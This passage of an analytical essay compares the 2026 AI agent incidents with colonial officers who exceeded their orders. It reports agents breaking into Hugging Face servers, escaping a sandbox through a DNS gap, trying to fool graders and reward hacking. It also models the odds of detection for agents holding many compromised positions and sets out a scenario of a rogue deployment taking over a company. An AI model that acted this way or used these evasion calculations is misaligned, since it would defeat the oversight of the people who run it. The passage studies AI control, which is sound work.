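The IEA also expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory that a manufacturer sells to a data centre can't also go into a phone, so people who don't use AI face a related shortage when they buy one. The market research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027 as memory grows scarce (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

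However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of AI servers in late 2026. A few days later, the outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some start-ups had overcommitted.

Processors are rival even when there is a surplus, since two programs can't use the same processing time. But a surplus reduces the harm an agent does by taking that time. An agent that occupies an idle server uses some of its owner's electricity, while one that occupies a busy server displaces somebody's work. Taking pasture likewise did less harm in a good year than in a drought.

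An agent also can't make a data centre by copying one. *Methodology*, in which the research group Epoch AI explains how it estimates the size of AI data centres, puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. An agent that wants much more computing power will have to pay for it, take it from an existing user or persuade somebody to provide it. In that respect, processors are much like nineteenth-century land, which nearly always belonged to somebody before the officer arrived.

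### Finding a building and finding an intruder

Because chips are physical, outsiders can locate and count them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips come in servers of eight that draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the cluster needs 2,500 servers and more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such a cluster is now small. The largest site that Epoch AI lists, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Ownership is also concentrated, with five companies owning 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which doesn't include every owner.

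Epoch AI's researchers find many of these sites from satellite images. They look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and cooling units with large fans, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. At a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers on one building, measured the fans and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

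The method has limits. The same researchers once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. They estimate that their database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, and say they can easily miss sites below 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements.

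But an AI agent running in a data centre without permission is harder to find than the data centre itself. If an agent took over a single server of the kind in the 20,000-chip example, it would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the power that Colossus 2 draws, which no satellite would show. Sastry and colleagues similarly note that individual copies of models need so little computing power that it is extremely hard to tell which machines are running them. The data centre's owner has to detect the agent from the inside, for instance by monitoring how much computing power and energy each user consumes.

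Sastry and colleagues add that owners can "easily" expel hackers once they detect them. That seems a little optimistic after July 2026, when agents got back into OpenAI's package store using material that earlier intruders had left behind. Expelling hackers is still much easier than expelling an army. The physical nature of chips therefore helps their owners and regulators respond once they know something is wrong, but it helps them much less to detect the problem.

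### What takes the place of the border

An agent that holds many systems has no perimeter to guard, but it can be noticed in more places. If each system's owner independently has a 2% chance per day of discovering the agent, the probability that it goes unnoticed on all n systems for a day is 0.98ⁿ. This is 82% for 10 systems and 36% for 50.

As holdings grow, an AI agent's exposure to discovery rises faster than a colonial governor's garrison costs. A governor who expands a circular territory to five times its area needs 2.2 times as many border posts. An agent that goes from 10 positions to 50 can expect five times as many discoveries, up from one every five days to one a day. On this measure, digital expansion should be more self-limiting than colonial expansion was.

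Whether it does depends on how long the agent needs and on what it loses when someone finds it.

| Positions | All unnoticed for an hour | All unnoticed for a day | All unnoticed for a week | At least one still unnoticed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98% | 87% | 55% |
| 10 | 99% | 82% | 24% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 96% | 36% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Whether an agent holds 1 position or 50 matters little if it can finish its task in an hour, but an agent that needs a week of complete secrecy should hold as few as it can.

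Suppose, too, that discovering one position exposes them all, because the agent used the same stolen credentials throughout. A single position then lasts an average of 49 full days before the day of its discovery. Ten positions last about four and a half days, which gives the agent 45 days of use in total, counting each position separately. Fifty positions last a little more than half a day, which gives it 29 days in total. Under these assumptions, the agent gets less total use from 50 positions than from one, and the only advantage is that it gets that use sooner.

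If the agent loses only the position that is discovered, the result reverses. Each position lasts the same time on average, however many others there are. The number of positions keeps growing as long as the agent uses each one to gain new ones at a rate above 2% a day. If the agent needs only one of its positions to survive, having more of them makes it safer, as the last column of the table shows.

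In practice, owners don't check independently. If one security team watches every system with the same software, a method that evades it in one place will probably evade it everywhere, and 50 positions may be hardly riskier to hold than one. But if the team searches for other intrusions after finding one, holding 50 positions is much riskier.

Staff also have to act on what they notice, and OpenAI's responders let the June evaluation continue after an alert. If staff act on only one discovery in four, the daily chance that they act against any given position is 0.5%, and the agent's chance of holding all 50 positions through the day rises from 36% to 78%.

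The cost of garrisons also restrains expansion differently from the risk of detection. A governor pays for his garrisons every year, and somebody in the capital sees the bill, even if the officer who caused it doesn't care. An agent faces no consequences until it is caught, so the risk restrains it only if it expects to be caught and being caught would interfere with its goal. The agents in the package store generated enough traffic to crash it, so they can't have given much weight to staying hidden.

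Detection can even encourage an agent to spread, as it did when agents on the German wiki backed up their pages. Making those copies took far fewer resources than annexing a colonial buffer, because text is easy to copy. An agent that protected itself by running spare copies of itself would need a processor for each one, so it would again be competing with other users, as an officer who annexed a buffer competed with the people who lived there.

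## Slow messages, fast agents and the delay before correction

Being discovered has no consequences for an agent until someone with authority acts on the discovery. The correction delay is the time between an agent's act and when such a person can stop or reverse it. On nineteenth-century frontiers, this delay was often long enough for an officer to start and win a war.

### Two months for a reply

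St Petersburg had a telegraph line to Orenburg from the 1850s, but Russian territory deep in Central Asia had no station until 1873. Messengers took a full month to cover the 1,500 km or so from Orenburg to the front. *Inadvertent Expansion* therefore puts the wait for a reply from the front at two months or more. Cherniaev marched on Chimkent and took it in nine days. When Miliutin heard of the earlier, failed attempt on the city, he complained that "communications are so slow that any instructions arrive too late." The next day he still telegraphed an order to hold Cherniaev back, which Anderson calls a largely futile exercise.

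Distance also let officers decide what the capital knew. Cherniaev's failed assault on Tashkent took place on 2 October 1864, but the tsar didn't hear about it until 2 December. The journey accounts for only about half of those 61 days, and Cherniaev's reluctance to report the assault probably explains most of the rest.

### Frere's thirty days

Sir Bartle Frere went to the Cape in 1877 as Britain's high commissioner to unite the colonies and Boer republics of southern Africa in a federation. He came to see the independent Zulu kingdom as a danger to the colony of Natal and an obstacle to his plan. The cabinet in London was heading for a war in Afghanistan and did not want another in Africa. In November 1878 the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, wrote to the prime minister that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph, and did not know whether he could with one. He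 thought it as likely as not that Frere was already fighting the Zulus.

On 11 December 1878, Frere's representatives handed Zulu envoys an ultimatum that, among other demands, gave King Cetshwayo thirty days to dismantle his military system. British troops invaded on 11 January 1879. On 22 January a Zulu army overran their camp at Isandlwana and killed about 1,300 soldiers and African auxiliaries. The news travelled by steamer and cable and reached London on 11 February.

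That is 20 days one way. At the same speed, a report sent on the day of the ultimatum would have reached London on 31 December, and an immediate reply would have got back around 20 January, nine days after the invasion. The thirty-day deadline was therefore too short for London to object, though Frere may not have chosen it for this reason.

Anderson lists the Zulu kingdom among his inadvertent cases and dates its acquisition to September 1879, when the British broke it up into thirteen chiefdoms.

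### What a telegraph changed

Anderson's data let us check whether Hicks Beach was right to blame the missing telegraph. *Inadvertent Expansion* classifies 251 of its 258 cases as intentional or inadvertent, and 55 of those (22%) were inadvertent. For each case, Anderson also recorded whether the territory had a station on the global telegraph network when the great power acquired it. Great powers inadvertently acquired 10 of the 131 territories with a station (8%) and 45 of the 120 without one (38%).

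The telegraph spread over the century and tended to reach places near the capital first, so this gap of 30 percentage points might reflect the date or the distance from the capital. Anderson controlled for both, as well as for geopolitical risk, whether the expansion was part of a wider war, whether it took the form of conquest or annexation, and the power and institutions of the expanding state. The gap fell to 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 38. Distance in kilometres made no detectable difference once the other factors were controlled for. This is consistent with delay mattering more than distance, though the two are hard to separate in practice.

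The data include only expansions that succeeded, so the 8% is not the chance that an officer with a telegraph would disobey. Officers with a telegraph may have seized less without permission, or capitals may have heard sooner and handed back more of the seized territory, which would have kept those seizures out of the data. The figures don't show which happened. The telegraph might also have made planned conquests easier, which would lower the inadvertent share without restraining officers. Territories with a station did have more planned conquests, 121 against 75. But with only 75, the inadvertent share would still have been about 12%, so this explains little of the gap.

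Ten cases of inadvertent expansion happened even though the territory had a telegraph station. Seven of the ten also carried considerable geopolitical risk, so the capital should have had a reason to refuse the gain as well as the means to communicate its refusal. Hicks Beach's doubt that a telegraph would have been enough was therefore reasonable.

### A fast link and a disobedient army

Japan's conquest of Manchuria shows that fast communication does not guarantee control. On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, which guarded Japan's railway zone there, blew up a short stretch of track, blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked. Tokyo could reach them by telegraph, but when the cabinet decided the next day not to widen the fighting, the army widened it anyway. Sympathizers in Tokyo had even used the telegraph to warn the plotters that a general was on his way to restrain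 them.

In the case of Manchuria, *Inadvertent Expansion* blames the Japanese army's independence from the civilian government, not slow communications. The conquest was also popular in Japan. One prime minister fell, and his successor was later assassinated. By March 1932, the government had accepted the conquest.

This was the last inadvertent expansion by a great power that Anderson found, but they have continued among smaller states. He cites data from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggesting that about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950 may have involved soldiers acting without orders from their civilian superiors. In April 1983, for example, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari seized islands in Lake Chad against the president's orders. The figure shows that a government that can reach its army at any moment may still fail to control it. It doesn't show that the telephone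 and radio made no difference, because Altman and Lee count attempts, whereas Anderson counts successes.

An order to a colonial officer worked only if he obeyed it. An AI operator can, at least in principle, shut down an agent without its cooperation, so the Kwantung Army's disobedience has no exact counterpart. But someone still has to notice a problem and want to stop the agent, and the shutdown has to work.

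### Counting acts instead of comparing speeds

It is tempting to say that AI is fast and empires were slow, but the two halves of that comparison point in opposite directions. A fast agent is harder to control, while fast messages make control easier. A more useful measure combines them:

acts completed before correction = rate of action × correction delay

In the year after Cherniaev took Aulie-Ata, he made four attacks on Chimkent and Tashkent, or about one every three months. At that rate, he would make about two-thirds of an attack, on average, during a two-month delay. St Petersburg could therefore hope to intervene after roughly one attack, but by then he could already have taken a city.

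The agents on the message board in July 2026 exchanged 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. At that rate, about 290 pass in 30 minutes and six in 35 seconds. The rate was high more because there were many agents than because each one was fast. With about 1,200 agents, each averaged about 58 messages and files, or fewer than 12 a day, which a busy office worker could match.

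The number of messages is also not a count of harmful acts, since some messages were questions and at least one was a refusal to take part. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions, not all of which were necessarily harmful. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which is a much narrower measure. The table spreads the actions over the same five days as the messages, and the servers over the roughly two days between the first command there and the lockout.

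| What is counted | Total | In 30 minutes | In 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and files | 70,000 | 290 | 6 |
| Recovered actions | 17,600 | 73 | 1.4 |
| Servers on which agents ran code | 41 | 0.4 | Under 0.01 |

Half an hour therefore seems long or short depending on what counts as an act. The averages also don't show that some acts mattered more than others. A delay long enough for only six messages could still include the one in which an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials with the others.

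Multiplying by the delay also assumes a steady rate, but the rate rises when agents recruit one another. Suppose the number taking part doubles every hour. Five hours of delay then allow 31 times as many acts as the first hour did (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), compared with five times as many at a steady rate. Colonial officers could call for reinforcements, but these had to march, so an extra week's delay did not multiply their numbers in this way. For AI agents, the formula can greatly underestimate how much an early hour of delay matters.

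### Where the time goes

The correction delay has three parts. Someone has to notice the act, decide what to do about it, and stop the agent.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assault on Tashkent, 1864 | 61 days until the tsar heard | Two more months until Miliutin's order to attempt nothing further | About a month for the order to travel |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 8 days | Probably under a day | 4 days for nearly all copies of the model family, 10 for the last |
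| OpenAI's second escape, September 2026 | 15 minutes | No decision needed if the automatic shutdown had worked | Two and a half hours |
| OpenAI's targets, August and November 2026 | 30 minutes once a monitor has found something | 30 minutes | 35 seconds |

The targets in the last row came from two sets of changes. In August, OpenAI announced that monitors reading its models' reasoning and actions would page staff about dangerous behaviour. The company aims to page them within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting it. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

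Together these allow about an hour between a monitor's finding and the halt. The July agents would have exchanged about 590 messages in that time, six of them during the 35-second step. Eliminating that step would therefore prevent very few messages, whereas noticing a day earlier would have prevented about 14,000.

OpenAI took far longer to notice the July attack than the new targets allow for deciding on a halt and carrying it out. Agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July. By then the agents had exchanged all 70,000 messages, so halting them within 35 seconds of the alert could not have prevented any of those messages. In the wallet case, OpenAI took 91 days to discover that a model had spent someone else's test tokens. In 1864, St Petersburg could have sent a message to the Central Asian front and received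 a reply in less time.

Part of the delay in noticing came from a failure to pass on what somebody already knew. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response in early July did not realize how significant the board was. This information took longer to reach them than a letter from Orenburg took to reach the front, even though messages within the company travelled quickly.

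OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That would be a large improvement, and it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the claim concerns an incident that investigators had already studied in detail, and the next one may look different. A page would also have helped only if responders acted on it. In June, responders let the evaluation continue after working out that agents were using the package store to leave each other messages and to reach other machines.

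More sensitive monitoring can make it harder to decide when to intervene. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 agents, staff would need 50 hours to rule out the 100 false alerts at half an hour each. Unless the company employs enough people to check them in parallel, either legitimate work will stop often or responders will learn to assume that alerts are false.

Stopping also took time in July. OpenAI halted the active test runs soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, but the research model and related models were also running elsewhere. The company reported that all of their workloads were shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

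On 20 September, OpenAI detected an escape quickly but was slow to stop it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got out of a restricted training environment after finding a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, five times the half hour that OpenAI had given its responders in August. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades the company had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

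The 35 seconds are therefore useful, as long as the system achieves them when other things are going wrong. OpenAI gives this figure for its own research systems, and customers who build agents on its models get weaker guarantees. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for these customers, explains that the monitor works alongside the agent, so a harmful action may already be complete when the monitor flags it. For some types of request, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the conversation automatically, and it doesn't cover one older interface. Even a record that a block succeeded doesn't confirm that the agent stopped, so the customer has to check, much as Miliutin had to wait to learn whether Cherniaev had followed his order.

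### What happens when nobody answers

In February 1865 Miliutin ordered Cherniaev to attempt nothing without specific instructions, but Cherniaev could still advance when no instructions arrived from St Petersburg.

An AI operator can arrange for an activity to stop, rather than continue, when no one responds. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts already does this in part, since staff are supposed to pause an activity unless they can show that the alert is false. In August the company was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged didn't respond. Its Control Room is built to stop the models' output if Control Room goes down. These measures wouldn't have helped during the eight days before the July alert, but they can limit the damage from slow or mistaken decisions, which colonial governments could do very little about.

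An operator can avoid the delay for some actions by requiring approval first. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has a mode in which a second model reviews, before it takes place, any action that needs special permission. In preliminary experiments on records from the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The reviewer was not in use during the evaluation. Requiring approval also slows legitimate work, so operators have reason to limit it to actions they can identify beforehand as risky.

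The ability to require approval before each action is probably the largest advantage that operators have over colonial governments. An officer two months away would have been of little use if a minister had to approve his every move, but an AI agent that has to wait a few seconds for permission is still almost as useful.

### Reading the record

Operators also have a detailed record of what the agent did, which ministers lacked. St Petersburg knew mostly what Cherniaev chose to report. OpenAI had message logs, the commands its agents had run, and much of the reasoning the agents had written before running them. The equivalent for London would have been to read Napier's private journal while he was still preparing to take Sind, and to find his admission that he had no right to take it.

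A large set of transcripts can take people decades to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300. If each was only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words (a token is a word or part of one), a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Investigators therefore have to let AI models do most of the reading, as Wijk and colleagues did, and then decide how much to trust the models.

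Agents can also try to falsify the record, as some did in July to fool the automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors and graders saw, and the company found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. This is encouraging, but a successful attempt would have been harder to observe. OpenAI recognized the attempts partly because the models described them openly in their reasoning, so an agent that wrote down less would be harder to catch.

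Checking a record one entry at a time may not reveal a problem, even if the record is complete and honest. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up on that step. The company concludes that when models work for hours, days or weeks, checking each action separately no longer shows the purpose of the whole run. A monitor then has to read much more before it can raise an alarm, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. Cherniaev's superiors had a similar problem, though they had far less to read, because each of his moves towards Tashkent could pass for reconnaissance until he attacked the walls.

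## How the centre can cut off, reward or undo an advance

A government that learned of an advance too late to prevent it still had some power over the officer responsible. It paid his soldiers, so in principle it could stop paying them. Afterwards it could decorate him, recall him or hand back what he had taken. AI developers have rough equivalents of all these powers, and they control supply much more tightly.

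### Conquests that promised to cost nothing

Officers who meant to exceed their orders sometimes assured the government that it would not have to pay. In July 1873 Admiral Dupré, the governor of French Cochinchina in southern Vietnam, told the government in Paris that he wanted to occupy Hanoi, the capital of the northern region of Tonkin, and that he was not "asking for approval or reinforcements". The government forbade any conquest, but Dupré sent a naval officer, François Garnier, to settle a trade dispute in Hanoi.

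Garnier left Saigon with about eighty men and two small gunboats, and 88 more troops followed. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, his force in Hanoi came to about 450. The rest of the men belonged to Jean Dupuis, the French arms dealer whose dispute Garnier had come to settle. In November they took the city's citadel in less than two hours and lost one man. The defenders had swords, spears and stones. Garnier could not have found gunboats and modern artillery in Tonkin, but he had brought the small amount he needed.

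French officers in the western Sudan, a region centred on what is now Mali, were also hard to restrain. Kanya-Forstner's history of their campaigns, *The conquest of the Western Sudan* (1969), is subtitled "a study in French military imperialism". In the mid-1890s Colonel Bonnier marched on Timbuktu without authorization. Military History Online's *Marching to Timbuktu* recounts that when the colony's governor ordered him back, he refused and promised that the conquest would require no new French spending. A lieutenant had already rushed ahead to the town with a river flotilla, so Bonnier could also present his march as a rescue. The governor dismissed him and Paris ordered his recall, but Bonnier cited military necessity and stayed in the field until Tuareg fighters attacked his column. Cutting the next year's budget could not have stopped a march already under way.

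The French government also did not always try hard to restrain its officers. When it sent Captain Paul Voulet from Senegal towards Chad in 1898, his orders were "deliberately vague", according to *The Killer Trail* in the *London Review of Books*.

Reinforcements from home probably mattered more to Henri Rivière, a naval officer who exceeded his orders and retook the Hanoi citadel in April 1882. He made no further conquests for almost a year. Then another 700 soldiers arrived in late February 1883, and by the end of March he had occupied a port and captured the citadel of Nam Dinh. He told a friend that he was doing what the government "couldn't make up their minds to make me do". Keeping those soldiers at home might have stopped him, but the naval minister who organized the reinforcement favoured a more aggressive policy in Tonkin.

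### Lugard's army at Zaria

Frederick Lugard, Britain's high commissioner in Northern Nigeria, spent much of 1902 preparing to conquer Kano and Sokoto, two Muslim states that Britain claimed but did not control. *The Fulani Empire of Sokoto* (Johnston, 1967) reconstructs how Lugard kept this from London. In October he mentioned in a dispatch about a boundary survey that he might have to visit Sokoto "with a strong force". On 21 November he budgeted for governing Sokoto, Kano and Katsina the following year, though he had not yet conquered any of them, and explained in a short note that the crisis could not wait much longer. He didn't send a telegram, which would have reached London in a day or two, while dispatches took over a month.

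The Colonial Office found out on 5 December, when London newspapers printed a Reuter report about military preparations at Zaria, the British post nearest Kano. Four days later a minister told the Commons that Lugard had "constantly" tried to establish friendly relations with both rulers, according to Hansard (1902). By Johnston's account, Lugard had sent the sultan of Sokoto a proclamation and two letters in almost three years, and both letters reported military action he had already taken.

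When London asked Lugard for his plans, he answered that Kano was preparing to provoke a war and that the garrison at Zaria was in danger. Johnston found no evidence that Kano was planning an attack. Its emir had left for Sokoto on 2 January with half his fighting men, and he was 250 miles away when the British marched. One official in London suspected Lugard of his "favourite policy of keeping silence until the coup has been made". The government still consented on 8 January, on the understanding that the campaign was defensive, and the troops set out on 29 January.

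That was 55 days after the newspaper report, so London had enough time to refuse by telegraph. But its only account of the danger came from Lugard.

It also had little immediate hold over his supplies. His own account, *Northern Nigeria. Report for 1902* (Lugard, 1903), describes a force of 1,020 African soldiers and some 60 Europeans. He assembled it without asking any other colony for troops, though he temporarily emptied the garrison of another province. Many of the soldiers came from the towns he meant to conquer. The British taxpayer was still paying "a very large sum" for Northern Nigeria every year, and Parliament could have reduced it. But that money maintained a standing regiment, and Lugard did not need a separate grant to march it to Kano.

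The government in London wanted more caution than Lugard did. It summoned 600 reserves from neighbouring colonies and sent General George Kemball to take command, but Lugard ordered the advance before Kemball arrived. He explained that the soldiers and carriers at Zaria, who numbered at least 2,000, ate one and a half tons of food a day, and that he could not feed them for another week without seizing grain from villages. During the advance, villagers sold the troops what they needed.

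The shortage of food therefore became a reason to advance. Lugard had gathered an army before he had permission, and this created a deadline that London could not easily argue with. But the figures come from Lugard himself, and he had another reason to hurry because he had been disputing London's choice of commander.

Kano fell in early February, with 14 British wounded. The Spectator (1903) concluded that even if Lugard had "anticipated the sanction of the Colonial Office", he kept its complete confidence. Later that month the government told the Commons that any advance on Sokoto would depend on the local situation (Hansard, 1903). Kemball, by then far from his own superior, Lugard, occupied Sokoto in March. He noted in a report printed in The Gazette that two days after the occupation he had still received no further orders from Lugard.

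### A model with no stores of its own

An officer with a month's food and ammunition can fight for a month after his government cuts him off. A hosted model, which runs on computers its operator controls, has no such reserve. It needs those computers for every word it writes and every command it sends, so it stops when the operator ends its run.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 set up something like outposts. OpenAI reports that one agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and that agents later used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. They also stored tools and credentials in somebody else's account on another service. But these machines only carried out the agents' commands. The models that wrote the commands ran on OpenAI's processors, as if colonial officers had run an outpost without ever leaving the capital.

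That made them easy to cut off once OpenAI knew what to look for, although it didn't find the last version until 29 July. The dependence is weaker in other arrangements.

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, because it has published the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Suppose 1,000 people hold copies and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting theirs on request. On average ten copies will remain, and the chance that all 1,000 are deleted is about 0.004%. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Whoever owns the processor a copy runs on can still stop that copy, but nobody can stop them all.

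A model could also run on processors without their owner's permission. To keep running, it would have to copy its weights out of the developer's systems, find machines powerful enough to run them, and replace those machines as their owners noticed. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that models can break into other people's computers and run commands there, but they include no known case of a model moving its own weights to such computers and continuing to run on them. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that models can't do this, because the July agents were trying to satisfy a scorer and had no obvious reason to leave.

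A model that rented a server with stolen or earned money would also have a supplier, though the supplier might not know who its customer was.

### Supplying a system without knowing it

Unplugging the machine, a common response to these risks, works for a hosted model as long as somebody knows there is a reason to do it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, described in August 2026 how such a reason might go unnoticed.

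In her scenario, agents first set up a "rogue deployment", a group of copies running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. They compromise the systems meant to detect them. The company keeps buying processors and training stronger models, and the agents draw those models into the group. As staff hand more of their work to AI, the group gains effective control of the company and of how it develops later models. Governments and armies may by then depend on the same AI systems, which would let the group seize power.

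Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step, though not necessarily the whole sequence, within six months, or by about February 2027. Her reasons were the scale of the July attack, the agents' cooperation in it, and her expectation that capabilities would keep improving very quickly. She noted that the July agents had made little effort to hide from people, but thought they could easily have hidden if that had been their aim.

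The scenario avoids the supply problem because the agents never need their own supply. Its weakness is that they must stay hidden for far longer than a few days while using processors that somebody has paid for. It also has about six steps, and if each has a 70% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the whole sequence has a 12% chance. At 90% per step, the chance is 53%. Much therefore depends on whether early success makes the later steps easier. Cotra expects it would, since each stronger model could help conceal the rest.

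Lugard's preparations are a mild precedent. For months London paid for troops he was preparing for a campaign it had not approved, and he controlled most of what it heard. An outsider revealed his preparations. Similarly, in July Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. A group of agents that had corrupted one company's monitoring would still have to hide from everyone whose systems it touched, but outsiders would have much less to notice if the group stayed entirely inside the company.

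### Keeping a conquest or giving it back

A government may reasonably keep a district that it would never have ordered anyone to take. Suppose the district is worth 10 to the government, and that conquering it would cost 6, garrisoning it 5, and the expected trouble with other powers 1. The government would lose 2 by ordering the conquest. But if an officer has already conquered the district, the 6 can't be recovered, and the government gains 4 by keeping it.

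Anderson calls this pressure sunk costs. The term usually suggests an error in reasoning, and politicians who could not bear to waste a victory may have made that error, but keeping the land can be the better choice even for someone who ignores the money already spent. Domestic politics and national honour also add a penalty for leaving. If withdrawal would lose the government 3 in popularity and prestige, it will keep the district until the expected trouble abroad exceeds 8.

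Withdrawing from Tashkent carried a large penalty, and Russia expected little trouble from staying. After the city fell, Gorchakov and Miliutin agreed that Cherniaev should eventually withdraw. But the emir of Bukhara was demanding a withdrawal, and on 23 July Gorchakov wrote, "We cannot retreat now. It is unthinkable to bow before the emir." The neighbouring khanates were weak and Britain barely reacted. Russia annexed the city in August 1866.

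In Tonkin, by contrast, Paris pressed for withdrawal. In December 1873 the Black Flags, a Chinese armed group that controlled the upper Red River, killed Garnier outside Hanoi. Dupré heard on 3 January and telegraphed Paris the next day, and on 7 January the naval minister told him to hasten the evacuation. France had lost a war to Prussia less than three years before. The minister had written in September that France had "not a single ally", and that he most feared how England and Germany would react.

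But Tonkin is weak evidence for the restraining effect of risk, because hardly anyone in Paris wanted to keep it. Ili, a valley in western China, is a better test. In 1871 Konstantin von Kaufman, the governor-general of Russian Turkestan, occupied it against orders while a rebellion kept the Chinese government out. St Petersburg promised to return it once China had restored control. When China did so, Russia demanded concessions before it would hand the valley back. A Chinese envoy agreed to them in 1879, but his government rejected the treaty and prepared for war.

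By then all three pressures were present. Russians had set up businesses in the valley, the acting foreign minister was worrying about the newspapers, and he and his colleagues wrote repeatedly about dignity. But *Inadvertent Expansion* reports that Russia had only about 5,000 troops in the area, facing a Chinese force thought to be as large as 180,000. Russia had also just fought an expensive war with Turkey. In February 1881 it agreed to return nearly all of the valley for nine million roubles, and it handed over the land a year later.

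| Seizure | Pressure to keep it | Trouble that leaders expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tashkent, 1865 | Strong, mainly honour | Little | Kept |
| Tonkin, 1873 | Weak | A crisis with Britain or Germany | Returned in 1874 |
| Ili, 1871 | Strong | War with China | Returned under the 1881 treaty |
| Tonkin, 1882–83 | Strong, mainly honour | Little | Kept |

The last row shows that expectations mattered even when they were wrong. French leaders dismissed the danger from China when they kept what Rivière had taken, but they were at war with China by December 1883.

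Money mattered more in these decisions than it had to the officers in the field, so a tight budget that had not stopped an officer from taking land could still give the central government a good reason to return it. The cost of the Turkish war helped to push Russia out of Ili, and Glenelg was under orders to save money when he gave up Queen Adelaide Province.

### Medals and training rewards

Tsar Alexander II called the capture of Chimkent "a glorious affair" and gave Cherniaev the St George's Cross, third class, for it. The government recalled Cherniaev after he took Tashkent, for disobedience and for mismanaging the occupation's finances. But the tsar embraced him when he got back, and War Ministry accounts largely cleared him. In 1882 he returned to Tashkent as governor-general, replacing Kaufman. Officers who followed Cherniaev's career could see that taking a city without permission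 had not ruined his prospects.

OpenAI found that it had also rewarded behaviour it did not want. In training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent used a weakness in the testing tool to reach the hidden copy and pasted the code into its answer. It received a reward, which reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. It says the reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same model without that reinforcement.

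Both the tsar and the grader rewarded a good result obtained by a forbidden method. The tsar's ministers could tell him that Cherniaev had exceeded his orders, but the grader had only the submitted code, which was correct.

A medal influences an officer through his judgment. Cherniaev could treasure it, ignore it or suspect that the tsar would be less pleased next time. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself, so a behaviour it has strengthened may persist where no reward is on offer.

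Repetition strengthens this effect. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and each round of training raises the odds of cheating by 10%. After 50 rounds it cheats in about 54% of them. If a better grader lowered the odds by 10% each round instead, the rate would fall to about 0.005%. Cherniaev received his cross once, and it affected other officers only if they heard of it and wanted one too, whereas every later copy of a trained model starts with the changed habit.

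The promotion of 1882 is a closer match than the medal, because it changed who held power on the frontier. A government that promotes officers who disobey successfully will end up with more of them in charge, even if no individual officer changes. But it makes these promotions one at a time, years apart.

Developers can go back to a version of the model saved before the habit took hold and retrain it from there. The tsar had no such way to restore Cherniaev to how he was in 1863. Developers must first work out when the habit appeared, though, and then pay to repeat the training.

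OpenAI is also changing what it rewards by expanding its use of graders that examine how a model completed a task and give credit for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The colonial equivalent would have been rewarding an officer for stopping at the river Arys and asking for instructions. Such a grader can still go wrong if it penalizes only the cheating it detects, because undetected cheating will keep its advantage. Cherniaev had a similar incentive when he delayed reporting his failed assault on Tashkent.

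### What OpenAI gave up

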